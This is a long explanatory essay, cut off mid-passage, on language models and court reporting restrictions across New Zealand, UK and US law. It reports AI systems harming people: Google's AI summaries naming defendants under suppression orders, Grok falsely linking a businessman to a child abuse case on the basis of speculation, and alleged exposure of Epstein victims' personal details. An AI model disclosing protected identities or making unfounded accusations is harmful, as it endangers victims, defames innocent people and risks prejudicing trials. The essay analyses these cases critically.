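# Should Language Models Obey National Reporting Restrictions on Pending Criminal Cases?

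## What are reporting restrictions, and how does a language model come to break them?

A reporting restriction is a legal rule or court order that limits what people may publish about a court case. Many countries have them, but their scope varies widely. Some keep damaging material about a defendant from jurors until the trial ends, some hide a child's identity, and some are judges' orders to keep a particular name or fact out of coverage of one case. A person who ignores them may face a fine or prison, often for contempt of court, which means conduct that interferes with the administration of justice or risks doing so. For a long time, mostly reporters, editors and their lawyers needed to know these rules. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI search summaries, now answer questions about the same cases, and two incidents in New Zealand show how they can break these restrictions.

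The first involved the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. In February 2025, RNZ's *Google's AI has been breaching New Zealand court name suppressions* (2025) revealed that these summaries had named people whom the courts had forbidden anyone to name. Lawyers in New Zealand and Australia call such a ban a suppression order. One of those named was Tim Jago, a former president of the ACT Party, who sexually abused two teenage boys in the 1990s. His order lasted two years. While it was in force in 2024, a user who asked Google for the name of the prominent political figure facing charges could get an answer that named Jago. According to the NZ Herald, he was publicly named the month before the story ran, which suggests the order lapsed around January 2025.

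A second Google feature, which shows what other people have searched for, also displayed suppressed names. Google had not told RNZ how this happened by the time the story ran, and the Attorney-General, Judith Collins, said nobody had raised the issue with her. The problem is older than AI summaries, since an automated Google email named a New Zealand murder suspect in 2018.

In the other incident the answer was false. In August 2025 an Auckland judge jailed a member of a wealthy New Zealand family for importing and possessing child sexual abuse material, and permanently suppressed his name, his family's name and the name of their high-profile company. Within days Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, wrongly stated that the man appeared to be the businessman Wayne Wright Jr. *Rich-lister wrongly linked by AI to child abuse case demands real culprit* (Harris, 2025) reports that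 Grok gave social media speculation as its basis. Wright wrote to Musk asking for a fix and warned that public speculation could have catastrophic consequences, according to *Grok wrongly names NBR Rich Lister as man involved in child porn* (Shepherd, 2025).

The two best-documented incidents are probably well documented because news outlets could describe them in full. The order in the Jago case had lapsed, and the answer in the Wright case was wrong. When an AI gives a correct answer under a live order, journalists can lawfully print very little. RNZ, for example, knew of other people whom Google was naming but could not say who they were, because the orders bound RNZ too. So the public record likely undercounts the breaches, though it's hard to say by how much.

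### What the restrictions are for

Jurors are supposed to decide a case on the evidence they hear in court. A juror who reads online that the defendant has earlier convictions for the same offence may be unable to disregard it, even if the judge tells the jury to. Some countries therefore forbid people to publish prejudicial material while a case is sub judice (still before the courts). Publication can be unlawful because of its timing, even if the material is true and everybody already knows the defendant's name. A court can also restrict publication by order. Courts of New Zealand's *O v New Zealand Customs Service* (2026) records a ban on publishing a judgment, or even its result, in the news media, on the internet or in any other "publicly available database" until the trial is finally over.

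Juvenile anonymity rules have a different aim, which is to stop people from identifying a child who is accused, a victim or a witness. For an accused child, the purpose is rehabilitation. Someone who commits a serious crime at fifteen has a better chance of a decent adult life if the crime is not the first thing every future employer finds. English judges rarely lift this protection because, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R v Mohammed Umar Khan exception direction judgment* (2025) explains, a court must put "very great weight" on the child's welfare, though other considerations can outweigh it.

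The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *JHE and AXD Ruling* (2025) shows what can shift this balance. It concerned whether to name two teenagers who had pleaded guilty, one of them three weeks short of adulthood. Arguments for naming them included that a little more anonymity would hardly help their rehabilitation, and that publishing their names would spare innocent asylum seekers from suspicion. The local youth justice service argued for keeping both names secret.

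Suppression orders in a single case exist mainly to keep victims and witnesses safe, but courts can make them for other reasons too. New Zealand's Criminal Procedure Act 2011 lists eight grounds for suppressing a defendant's name, including extreme hardship and danger to someone's safety. The judge in the case that Grok guessed at found two of the eight met, according to the business news outlet NBR. A young man known as LF relied on hardship and safety in a case that reached the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2024). He was 17 when he offended, but the adult courts sentenced him, and he had to argue for suppression there. He lost before the sentencing judge and again in the High Court. National security can also be a reason for suppression. The Law Association of New Zealand describes a case in which a highly suggestible man had a large collection of ISIS videos, and the court considered whether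 publicity might lead extremist groups to seek him out.

These orders are less common than the headlines suggest. Steven Price, a media law expert at Victoria University, told RNZ that only about one percent of New Zealand cases involve suppression, and only about a dozen a year involve a high-profile person. Most of the orders protect children or victims of sexual assault rather than the defendant. This matters when judging the harm from an AI breach, because the people protected are usually unknown to the public, even though famous defendants attract the searches and guessing.

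How a model can break one of these rules also depends on the rule. Suppression orders and juvenile anonymity rules usually protect a person's identity, so a model breaks them by giving a name or enough detail to work one out. A model can break a limit on prejudicial material without identifying anyone new. If a user asks a chatbot about the background of a man whose trial starts on Monday, an accurate summary of his criminal record might be exactly what the law is meant to keep from the jury.

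### How the protected information gets out

Retrieval is the route with the most evidence. When a user asks about a recent case, the system turns the question into a search, fetches web pages or social media posts, and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. If one of those sources contains the suppressed name, the answer can include it. Google never confirmed to RNZ that this happened with Jago, but it is the most likely explanation. Price's explanation was similar, in that he saw the AI breaches as the old problem of "people sticking something up online and other people finding it".

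Suppression orders create a harmful selection effect in search results. The local newspapers and broadcasters who know the case best leave the name out, so the pages that do contain a name come from foreign outlets that the order doesn't bind, people who are ignoring it, and people who are guessing. On ordinary news questions, a model that relies on its sources is partly protected because reliable outlets report the same thing. When a name is suppressed, the reliable outlets don't publish it, and the better they obey the order, the larger the share of rumour in the search results.

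A reporting restriction can make it unlawful to repeat a name even if it is already circulating. A London judge, Matthew Nicklin, said so in October 2026 in a civil privacy case brought by a celebrity known in court only as PPT, after people online had begun trying to unmask him. There is no report that AI played a part. TMZ's *Judge Warns Against Outing Anonymous Celebrity Amid Sex Scandal, Suicide Fears* (2026) reported Nicklin's warning that the restrictions applied to the public on social media as well as to the press, with up to two years in prison for contempt. Nicklin dismissed the man's claim in early November, as Camp (2026) recounts in *Case Law*, and the press then named him. While the order stood, a language model that treated the name's spread online as permission to repeat it would have been wrong about the law.

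Retrieval can also expose victims' identities. Price thought it very unlikely that Google's AI could retrieve victims' names, and said it would be more concerning if it did. A lawsuit in California now alleges that Google's AI Mode exposed personal information about victims of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though no suppression order is involved. The US Justice Department released files on Epstein in late 2025 and early 2026 with faulty redactions that left victims identifiable. The files ran to more than 3 million pages, according to Gizmodo's *Epstein Victims Sue Google, Claim AI Mode Exposed Personal Information*. About 100 survivors were exposed, according to the complaint (CP24, 2026).

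The survivors sued Google along with the government. They allege that Google indexed and cached the material, and that its AI Mode, which answers searches in prose, generated content through which anyone could contact the victims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data*. The Hans India's *Epstein Survivors Sue Google Over Alleged AI Data Exposure* reports that in one instance AI Mode allegedly gave a victim's full name and email address, with a clickable link for writing to her. The Justice Department, Google and xAI, the company behind Grok, have all asked the court to dismiss the claims, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional*. No court has ruled on these allegations. Still, they suggest that Price's reassurance holds only while victims' names stay off the web, and one careless release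 by an official body can put them there.

A model can also disclose a name without searching, by recalling it from training. Models can reproduce details that appear often enough in their training text. Suppose newspapers name a suspect on Monday and a judge suppresses the name on Thursday. The newspapers can edit their websites, but a model trained on Tuesday's copies may still produce the name a year later, and nothing in those copies marks it as secret. Neither New Zealand incident is good evidence of recall, however. Grok was answering about a man sentenced only days before, and it pointed to social media speculation. Recall seems a greater risk in cases that drew heavy coverage before the order, or that foreign media covered throughout.

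The remaining route is inference, in which the model works out a name that no single source gives. When people do this, media lawyers have long called it jigsaw identification, which means working out a protected person's identity by combining details that are each harmless alone. In an invented example, the accused is one of 400 teachers in a town. One report says that he teaches at a secondary school, which leaves 150 candidates. Another mentions that he coaches rowing, which leaves four. A school newsletter thanks the staff covering for one of those four, who has been absent since the week of the arrest. Anyone who reads all three can work out who he is, although none of them names him as the accused.

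Courts try to guard against this by suppressing more than names. In *J v The King*, Williams (2026), a New Zealand Supreme Court judge, suppressed the applicant's name, address, occupation and "identifying particulars" for about three weeks. The jigsaw problem also explains why the Auckland judge's order extended to a company. Harris (2026), in *Future partners have 'right to know' of wealthy family member's child abuse*, reported that the company's lawyer argued at a High Court hearing in June 2026 that the company's suppression depended on the man's name staying secret too.

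A language model mostly reduces the effort of identifying someone. A curious neighbour might need an evening to find the newsletter, but a model with search can read dozens of pages in seconds, and the user can give it local clues that aren't on any website. Even a refusal can help identify the person. If a chatbot discusses three of the rowing coaches but declines to discuss the fourth, the user can probably infer that the fourth is the one involved in the case.

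### When the model guesses wrong

Grok's claim about Wright disclosed no protected information, because the suppression order protected someone else. Even if X had given Grok a complete list of suppressed names in New Zealand and a filter that blocked every one, Wright's name would not have been on the list. A model could therefore comply with every suppression order in the country and still make the same claim about Wright.

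Chatbots also produce false accusations when no reporting restriction applies. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) describes a suit that the activist Robby Starbuck brought in April 2025, alleging that a chatbot had wrongly said he was involved in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The parties settled four months later. In another suit, a Minnesota solar company sued after an AI platform wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, and the company says customers left as a result.

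A suppression order makes this kind of mistake more likely and harder to correct. It is more likely because of the selection effect. Careful sources won't print the true answer to "who is he?", so the material that is easy to find is guesswork. The user has no good way to tell a leak from a guess. The Jago answer was right and the Wright answer was wrong, but each gave a name in reply to the same sort of question. The mistake is harder to correct because the usual remedy for a false rumour is to publish the true name, which the order forbids. The Herald could report that the accusation against Wright was false, but not who the man really was. In a small country with few very rich families, each public denial also rules out one candidate, so clearing an innocent person makes jigsaw identification easier.

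Wright concluded that the offender should name himself, and that name suppression should not be available to people who go to prison unless publication could affect children. Harris reported that Matthew Davie, the prosecutor in the Crown's appeal against the suppression, told the High Court in June 2026 that social media or AI had wrongly labelled two wealthy New Zealanders as the defendant, and that innocent people should not have to suffer for the man's offending. This is much the same as the argument about innocent asylum seekers in the English ruling on the two teenagers, except that here the suspicion comes partly from AI. The company's lawyer raised the opposite risk, that people might mistake other members of the family for the offender if his name came out. The judge reserved his decision. The man still had permanent name suppression when he left prison on parole in July, according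 to Indian Weekender's *Wealthy family member convicted over child abuse material released on parole* (2026).

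## What does UK law forbid people to publish about a pending case?

In both New Zealand incidents, a judge had made an order about one man. UK judges make such orders too, but the most important UK rule on crime reporting, in the Contempt of Court Act 1981, applies without one. It covers every criminal case in the country from an early stage, usually the arrest. Other statutes protect the identities of children in court and of people who report sexual offences. A writer can therefore break the law without knowing that a case or an order exists.

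### The strict liability rule

Under the strict liability rule, the core of the 1981 Act, a publication can be contempt if it tends to interfere with the course of justice in a particular case, whatever the publisher intended. An editor who prints a suspect's criminal record can therefore be in contempt even if the aim was to warn the neighbours.

On its own, that rule would cover a great deal of ordinary journalism, so the Act narrows it. The rule applies only to publications, meaning speech, writing or any other communication addressed to the public or a section of the public. A chatbot's reply to a single user may or may not fit that definition. The case must be active when the publication appears, and the publication must create a "substantial risk" that the proceedings will be "seriously impeded or prejudiced". A court must find this beyond reasonable doubt. These limits do not protect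 people who deliberately try to interfere with a trial, because judges can still punish them under the older common law.

### When a case is active

Under Schedule 1 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a criminal case becomes active at the earliest of several events. This is usually an arrest without a warrant, but it can also be the issue of an arrest warrant or a summons, or a charge. The case then stays active until the defendant is acquitted or sentenced, or the authorities drop it, so it is still active between a guilty verdict and sentencing.

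Suppose police arrest a man in March and charge him in June. A jury convicts him the next January, a judge sentences him in February, and he applies for permission to appeal in April. His case is active from the arrest until the sentence, inactive for about two months, and active again once he applies to appeal. If the appeal judges then order a new trial, an article about his earlier convictions that was lawful during those two months could become a serious contempt.

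Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a case has stopped being active. Since 2018, a case in England and Wales has stayed active after a suspect is released without charge until someone tells the suspect that there will be no prosecution. The schedule doesn't require anyone to tell the public. In Northern Ireland, a case that began with an arrest without warrant ends when the police release the suspect without charge, unless they release him on bail. In Scotland, the prosecutor has to abandon the case expressly or drop it for good in court. A spoken charge makes a case active in the rest of the UK, but not in Scotland.

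So a report that police have released a man without charge can mean that the rule no longer applies if he was arrested in Belfast, but probably still applies if he was arrested in Birmingham. A model would need the location of the arrest and, in England and Wales, might also need details of a conversation or letter that no journalist has heard or read.

### How much risk is too much?

Most crime reporting carries some risk to a trial, but newspapers clearly went too far in their coverage of Christopher Jefferies. Police arrested him on 30 December 2010 on suspicion of murdering his tenant, Joanna Yeates. He was innocent and was never charged, and in May 2011 another man, Vincent Tabak, admitted killing her. Within two days of Jefferies's arrest, the Daily Mirror had linked him to paedophile offences and an old murder. The Sun had portrayed him as a stalker, obsessed with death, who let himself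 into other residents' flats, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Daily Mirror and The Sun in contempt over Jo Yeates murder case* (2011).

The High Court found the Mirror and the Sun in contempt in July 2011. It fined the Mirror's publisher £50,000 and the Sun's £18,000, according to *Attorney-General v (1) MGN Limited (2) News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2011), a case summary by the media barristers' chambers 5RB.

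Although Jefferies never went on trial, the court assessed the risk on the day of publication, when a trial was still possible. The judges accepted that jurors generally behave responsibly and that any prejudice might have faded in time, but they were troubled by the effect on witnesses. Someone who remembered Jefferies as a decent neighbour might have read the Mirror, decided they must have been wrong about him, and not come forward. 5RB notes that earlier courts had not analysed this argument. The judges also saw a risk to Tabak's trial, since the defence might have used the coverage to shift suspicion back onto Jefferies.

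This widens the range of risky chatbot answers. If a user asks what a newly arrested man is like, a chatbot could reply with a character sketch drawn from gossip, with no criminal record in it and nothing that looks like evidence. The Jefferies ruling suggests that such a sketch could still impede a trial if it reached enough people.

Prejudice to jurors is the more familiar problem. In 2012 the High Court found that two newspaper publishers had created a substantial risk of serious prejudice by printing material about a suspect that the jury had not heard in court, according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA) summary, *Attorney General v (1) Associated Newspapers Ltd (2) MGN Ltd* (2012).

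Taking the material down quickly may not protect the publisher from a fine. In *Attorney General v Associated Newspapers Ltd and News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2011), the Daily Mail and the Sun had each put a photograph online without cropping it enough to avoid prejudice. One of them removed it after a few hours, but the court still fined them £15,000 each.

The law has no list of forbidden facts that software could simply apply. The first of Lord Justice Schiemann's ten principles for applying the test is that each case depends on its own facts, according to a consultation paper on the Ministry of Justice's website. The nearest thing to a list comes from the Law Commission, the independent body that advises the government on law reform in England and Wales. In its *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025), the Commission considers a suspect's name, age, nationality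 and ethnicity generally unlikely to create a serious enough risk, but it declines to call any category always safe. Immigration status, for instance, is usually harmless but could prejudice a trial for an immigration offence in which that status is the main issue.

To follow this part of UK law, a model, or whoever designs its rules, would therefore have to judge how a particular fact might affect a particular trial, so a filter that blocks certain words would be a poor fit. Newspapers pay lawyers to make this judgement and still sometimes get it wrong.

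### Defences, postponement orders and the Attorney General

Section 3 of the Act gives a defence of innocent publication. A publisher has to show that they took all reasonable care and didn't know or have reason to suspect that the case was active. A blogger who searched the news and the police website for any sign of an arrest might succeed, but one who never looked would probably fail. The defence doesn't help a publisher who knew about the arrest but misjudged the risk.

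Distributors have their own version of this defence. A newsagent, for example, must show that they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that the newspaper contained such material. Which version would apply to a chatbot provider depends on whether the provider counts as the publisher of the chatbot's answer.

Section 5 protects good-faith discussion of public affairs, as long as any risk to a particular case is "merely incidental". In the week a man goes on trial for a robbery he allegedly committed on bail, a columnist might argue that courts grant bail too easily. That general argument is probably protected. But if the columnist uses the man as the main example and describes his criminal record, the risk to his trial is hard to call incidental.

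Section 4 protects fair and accurate reports of what happens in open court if they are published in good faith and at the time. It may not cover a chatbot's answer that repeats such a report a year later, shortly before a retrial, because the answer isn't obviously contemporaneous. The answer might still be lawful if it creates no substantial risk.

A judge can also use section 4(2) to postpone reports of a hearing if this is necessary to avoid a substantial risk of prejudice to that case or to another that is pending or imminent. Judges find this useful for successive linked trials, because later juries shouldn't learn how the earlier trials went. The case against the activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, better known as Tommy Robinson, involved an order that banned any report of one trial until that trial and all the related ones were over.

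Yaxley-Lennon had livestreamed to a Facebook page that about 1.2 million people liked or followed, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. The Attorney General accused him of breaching the order and of creating a substantial risk under the strict liability rule, and in 2019 the High Court found him in contempt. The strict liability rule still applies when a court has made an order, so one broadcast can break both.

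In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a case under the strict liability rule can be started only by the Attorney General, by someone with the Attorney General's consent, or by a court on its own initiative. The Attorney General is a government minister and the government's chief legal adviser. A suspect whom a newspaper or a chatbot has vilified can't start a case without that consent, though he may be able to sue for libel, as Jefferies did. The consent requirement doesn't apply in Scotland.

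The Law Commission values this consent requirement as a protection for free expression, because it limits the number of cases against publishers. It also makes a provider's risk hard to estimate, because the provider has to guess both how a court would assess the danger to a trial and whether one minister would think the case worth bringing. Contempt cases for breaking a court order don't need this consent. The Law Commission thinks that more than 100 people a year probably receive an immediate or suspended sentence for contempt of all kinds, though poor records make the exact number uncertain.

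### Children and complainants

Under the rules on identity, nobody has to show that naming a protected person would affect a trial. Breaching most of these restrictions is a criminal offence in itself, according to Channel 4's legal guide, *Contempt and reporting legal proceedings*.

In the youth courts of England and Wales, which deal with most defendants under 18, anonymity is automatic under section 49 of the Children and Young Persons Act 1933. When a child appears in an adult court, the judge decides whether to grant it under section 45 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Such an order forbids publishing anything likely to lead the public to identify the child as someone involved in the case. Besides the child's name, this could include a school, a street or a photograph of a parent.

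A judge can later lift the order if the interests of justice require it, or if the order places a substantial and unreasonable restriction on reporting and lifting it is in the public interest. Warwick Crown Court's ruling on the two teenagers, *R v JHE and AXD* (2025), shows how difficult that decision can be.

JHE and AXD, two 17-year-old asylum seekers from Afghanistan, had pleaded guilty to raping a 15-year-old girl. The youth court sent them to the Crown Court for sentence with a section 45 order in place. Judge Sylvia de Bertodano delayed the sentencing so that the media could argue for naming them, although nobody had yet asked to. Four news organisations then applied to name them.

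She had to apply principles that conflict. Open justice is the starting point, and anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it with clear evidence. But a defendant's youth is normally a good enough reason for anonymity. After a conviction, the case for publication becomes stronger, especially if the crime is serious.

The defence argued that even a short period of anonymity was valuable. It said that if newspapers couldn't print the names while the story was fresh, interest would fade and the boys could settle into custody without being notorious. The prosecution stayed neutral, but pointed out that the press could already report the crime and the defendants' nationality and immigration status. It also suggested compromises, such as allowing the press to publish the names but not the former addresses. JHE's lawyer wanted the nationality and immigration status kept secret too, to avoid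 disorder, but the judge rejected that outright.

On 8 December 2025 the judge allowed the press to name both JHE and AXD. She reasoned that they would be in custody long after they turned 18, so their names would come out during their sentences anyway. She also thought that secrecy could inflame the public debate and lead people to target someone innocent. The first argument is strong for JHE, who had about three weeks of anonymity left, but weaker for AXD, who had more than ten months. The judge acknowledged that AXD's case involved "more of a balance".

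Her decision took effect the same day, once the defence confirmed that it wouldn't challenge the ruling. Until then, publishing the names could have been a crime. A chatbot that relied on a week-old list of restrictions would have withheld the names after they became public, a fairly harmless mistake. If a judge had imposed a new order that day, the same delay would have revealed a child's identity.

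Anonymity under section 45 also ends automatically when the child turns 18. Even if the judge had ruled the other way, the press could have named JHE on 1 January 2026. That date came from an official age assessment, and outsiders usually have no reliable way to find out a protected child's birthday. To follow the rule exactly, a provider would need to know a lot about the people whose privacy the law protects.

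The girl in the case is protected for much longer, because the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992 gives lifelong anonymity to anyone who reports a rape or most other sexual offences. The anonymity begins with the allegation, so it can apply before any arrest, and it continues if the jury acquits or the police never charge anyone. A model that checked only whether a case was active would miss this protection.

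The ban on identifying a victim is also easy to break by accident, through jigsaw identification. For example, after a man is convicted of abusing his stepdaughter, one newspaper might print his name but call the victim only "a girl", while another leaves out his name but reports that a local man abused his stepdaughter. Neither story identifies her on its own. But if a chatbot retrieves both, matches them by court and date, and combines them in one answer, any reader who knows the family can tell who she is.

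### What the Law Commission wants to change

The rules on what people may say after an arrest became especially contentious after the murders in Southport in July 2024 and the riots that followed. The Law Commission published the first part of its final report on contempt on 18 November 2025. The report recommends replacing the distinction between civil and criminal contempt with four forms of contempt. Two of these, disrupting a hearing and deliberately interfering with justice in some other way, have little to do with ordinary reporting. The other two, publishing prejudicial material while a case is active and breaking a court order, cover most of the ways a chatbot might commit contempt.

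For publication, the biggest change is that a case would become active when the police or prosecutors charge a suspect, rather than at arrest. It would stop being active at the verdict or guilty plea, rather than at sentencing. *Contempt of court* (McNamara and Schaefer, 2026) explains that the later start would make things easier for publishers and give the authorities more room to counter misinformation. The test of a substantial risk of serious prejudice or impediment would stay the same.

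The new rule would give less protection to people like Jefferies, who was never charged. His case would never have become active, so the articles of December 2010 and January 2011 would not have been contempt by publication. The general form of contempt would still apply before a charge, but only to someone who intended to interfere with justice, which is hard to prove against a newspaper whose motive was to sell copies. Suspects would have to rely more on other laws. The law firm Peters & Peters (2026) notes that the change could expose them to hostile coverage between arrest and charge, although privacy law would still protect their identities in that period.

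Another recommendation would require whoever brings a contempt case to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the publisher was aware of a risk that the criminal case was active. At present, publishers who say they didn't know the case was active have to prove it. The Law Commission regards the change as smaller than it sounds, because the innocent-publication defence already means that liability isn't truly strict. That is probably right for newspapers, but the change could matter more for chatbots, because the people who run a chatbot may know nothing about the case it describes, and it isn't clear whose awareness would count.

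The Law Commission rejected a broader public interest defence for publishers, including one based on public safety or national security. It would keep the existing protection for public discussion and clarify that whether a risk is "merely incidental" depends on how closely the publication relates to the case. A provider could not defend a prejudicial answer simply by arguing that users had a right to know.

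Breaking a court order would be contempt whether or not the publisher meant to interfere with justice, but there would be defences for accidents and innocent mistakes of fact. If the order bound everyone, as some anonymity orders do, a person could also avoid liability by proving that they didn't know about it. That defence would help a provider that had honestly missed an order, but not one that had received a copy and failed to act on it.

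Lawyers disagree about how much the present law needs fixing. The judges in the Jefferies case were confident that the 1981 Act was compatible with the right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Law Commission has now concluded that the contempt laws may breach that right, according to Solicitor News' *Contempt laws may breach free speech rights says Law Commission after three year study*.

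None of these proposals is law yet. In its *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026), the Ministry of Justice told Parliament in February only that the government was considering them. The second part of the Law Commission's report, which will cover the remaining issues and include a draft Bill, was originally due in 2026. By June the Law Commission expected to publish it in early 2027, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), and its project page, *Contempt of court*, now gives spring 2027.

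The review covers only England and Wales. If Parliament adopted the proposals there without changing the law in the rest of the UK, an arrest would still make a case active in Glasgow but no longer in Manchester. A single rule for the whole UK would then be wrong in one of those cities.

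## Why does US law permit most of what UK law forbids?

If Jefferies had been arrested in Boston, the newspapers that vilified him might have faced libel suits, but almost certainly not a contempt case. American judges share the worry behind the UK rules, because the Sixth Amendment promises defendants an impartial jury. But the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Since the 1940s the Supreme Court has expected trial judges to protect a jury mainly by managing their courtrooms and the people who work in them, and to leave publishers alone.

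### How American judges lost the power to punish newspapers

American judges once had much the same power as English ones. Before 1941, a judge in most US jurisdictions who took offence at an article or a cartoon could fine or jail the publisher, according to *Contempt by Publication* (1962), an article in the Missouri Law Review. The U.S. Supreme Court largely ended that power in *Bridges v. California* (1941).

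The ruling covered two appeals. Harry Bridges, a labour leader, had published a telegram that criticised a judge's decision and suggested that enforcing it would cause a strike. The Los Angeles Times had run an editorial called "Probation for Gorillas?" about two union members convicted of assaulting nonunion truck drivers. It warned the judge, who was due to sentence them about a month later, that probation would be a serious mistake. The California courts fined the newspaper's publisher $300 because the editorial had a "reasonable tendency" to interfere with justice.

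Justice Hugo Black, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that a court cannot punish speech merely because it tends to interfere with justice. The harm has to be "extremely serious" and its imminence "extremely high". California's side argued that English judges had punished such publications for centuries, and that the First Amendment had not removed this power. Black replied that Americans had adopted the amendment to get more freedom than English law gave them. He also objected that a ban on discussing pending cases silences people when the public is most interested, and that a case can stay pending for years. The same objection applies to the UK's restrictions on reporting active proceedings, although the 1981 Act's risk test limits how much speech they cover.

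Both publications in *Bridges* were aimed at judges. Black refused to assume that an editorial would intimidate a judge, and the Times's views on unions were already well known in Los Angeles. This reasoning is weaker for a juror who reads about a confession that the judge has excluded from the trial. In *Craig v. Harney* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to newspapermen who had reported a case unfairly and attacked the judge while he was considering whether to grant a new trial, but that case also concerned pressure on a judge.

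### Sheppard and the duty of the trial judge

The worst American example of prejudicial publicity is probably the trial of Sam Sheppard, a doctor near Cleveland whose wife was beaten to death in July 1954. A front-page editorial demanded an inquest, and the coroner called one the same day. He held it in a school gymnasium in front of several hundred spectators, with equipment for live broadcasting. The newspapers later printed the names and addresses of all 75 potential jurors, who then received anonymous letters and phone calls about the case. During the trial, a broadcaster reported that a woman under arrest in New York said she had borne Sheppard's child. Two jurors admitted hearing this. The judge asked them whether it would affect their judgement, and accepted their answer that it wouldn't.

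The jury convicted Sheppard in December 1954. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Sheppard v. Maxwell* in June 1966, and a second jury acquitted him. An English court might have held the newspapers in contempt, but Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the opinion, mostly blamed the trial judge, who had announced from the start that nobody could restrict what the press reported. Clark thought the judge had overlooked his other options. He could have limited the number of reporters in the courtroom, kept witnesses away from them, and forbidden lawyers, police and court staff to leak prejudicial material. He could also have delayed the trial, moved it or isolated the jury. Because these steps would have been enough, Clark did not decide whether a court could ever punish "a recalcitrant press".

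### The Nebraska test

Ten years later the Court decided whether a judge could forbid the press to report information about a pending case. In October 1975, someone murdered six members of one family in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. Police arrested Erwin Simants the next morning. A few days later the trial judge, Hugh Stuart, ordered the press not to report certain information until a jury had been chosen. The banned information included Simants's confession, a note he had written on the night of the killings, and the exact terms of the order. Nebraska's highest court narrowed the ban to confessions, admissions to anyone except journalists, and other facts "strongly implicative" of Simants.

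An order of this kind is a prior restraint, which forbids speech in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. US courts treat prior restraints with particular suspicion. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained that the threat of later punishment may "chill" speech, but a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time, before anyone can appeal.

In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the harm from pretrial publicity was serious and likely enough to justify an order restricting reporting. It examined the amount and kind of publicity, whether other measures would reduce its effects, and whether the order would prevent the harm. The Court ruled against the order, although its aim was reasonable and it had only a few weeks to run.

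The state's case was strongest on publicity. Burger accepted that coverage would be intense and might affect the jury. But Stuart had found only that publicity "could" impair a fair trial, and Burger called Stuart's view of its effect on jurors speculative.

Neither Nebraska court had found that other measures (questioning jurors, delaying the trial or moving it) would fail. Nebraska law allowed a move only to a neighbouring county, where people had seen the same coverage, but Burger wrote that such a law must sometimes give way to the right to a fair trial. He added that Lincoln County and its neighbours had more than 80,000 people to draw a jury from.

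The order was also unlikely to work. A Nebraska judge had little power over publishers elsewhere, and the state's highest court conceded that even the news organisations in the case could have ignored the order if they hadn't joined the proceedings to challenge it. In a town of 850, people would talk anyway, and Burger thought rumours might do more damage than accurate news. The false accusation against Wayne Wright in New Zealand is a modern example. Witnesses had also already described the confession at a public hearing, and the Court held that a judge cannot stop the press from reporting what happens in open court.

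All nine justices agreed that the order was invalid, but they disagreed about whether such an order could ever be valid. Burger left open the possibility that a judge might someday justify one. Justice William Brennan and two colleagues would have ruled out all prior restraints meant to protect a jury. In practice, Brennan's position has nearly prevailed. Soon after the ruling, a New York Law Journal column surveyed the lower courts and found that gag orders against the press were barely viable. Nebraska Public Media's *Ironclad free press ruling remains unchallenged 40 years after Nebraska case* suggests that this was still true four decades later.

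Burger also wrote that Britain could manage its stricter system because it had a smaller, unified court system and its judges did not have to apply a written constitution. The second reason is somewhat weaker now that UK judges apply the European Convention on Human Rights. But Article 10 of the Convention expressly allows restrictions that protect the authority and impartiality of the courts, whereas the First Amendment lists no exceptions.

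### Names that officials have let out

The rules on identifying suspects differ just as sharply. In July 1976 an 11-year-old boy appeared at a hearing in Oklahoma after the fatal shooting of a railroad worker. State law closed juvenile hearings unless the judge opened them, but reporters attended and nobody objected. The judge later ordered the media not to publish the boy's name or picture. In *Oklahoma Publishing Co. v. District Court* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order because reporters had learned the boy's identity at the hearing with the judge's full knowledge.

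That left open what happens when reporters find a name without official help. *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.* (Burger, 1979) arose from a West Virginia school shooting in which a 14-year-old allegedly killed a classmate. Reporters heard of the shooting on the police radio, went to the school and got the boy's name by asking witnesses, police and a prosecutor. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to print the name without a judge's permission. The Charleston Daily Mail left it out of its first story, then printed it the next day, after a rival newspaper and three radio stations had made it public. Prosecutors charged both newspapers.

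The Court ruled for the newspapers. If a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state can punish its publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The boy's rehabilitation did not meet that standard. The law also covered only newspapers, so it hadn't stopped the radio stations from naming him.

The case also shows that most US states placed the duty to keep a child's name confidential on the people who ran juvenile hearings and held the files. All 50 states had laws making juvenile proceedings confidential in some way, but only five punished outsiders for publishing a name. A US juvenile court can therefore close its hearings and seal its records while a local newspaper lawfully names the defendant. A chatbot that repeats the newspaper's report is probably in the same legal position as the newspaper, if the First Amendment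 covers its answers at all.

Justice William Rehnquist agreed that this law was invalid, but he thought that a state should be able to ban every medium from naming a child. He argued that confidential records do little good if reporters can get the name from a bystander. He also pointed out that an employer could undo a state's promise to erase a juvenile record by visiting the local newspaper's archive. His argument is stronger now than it was in 1979, because an employer can ask a chatbot instead, but the majority's rule is still the law.

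The Court went further by protecting a newspaper that had published a rape victim's name, in a case where the harm was much more obvious. In October 1983 a woman known as B.J.F. told a Florida sheriff's department that a stranger had robbed and raped her. The department put a report with her full name in its pressroom, where a trainee reporter copied it. The Florida Star then printed her name, against its own policy. A man phoned her mother and threatened to rape B.J.F. again, and B.J.F. moved home and sought police protection. A jury awarded her $100,000 under a state law against publishing such names.

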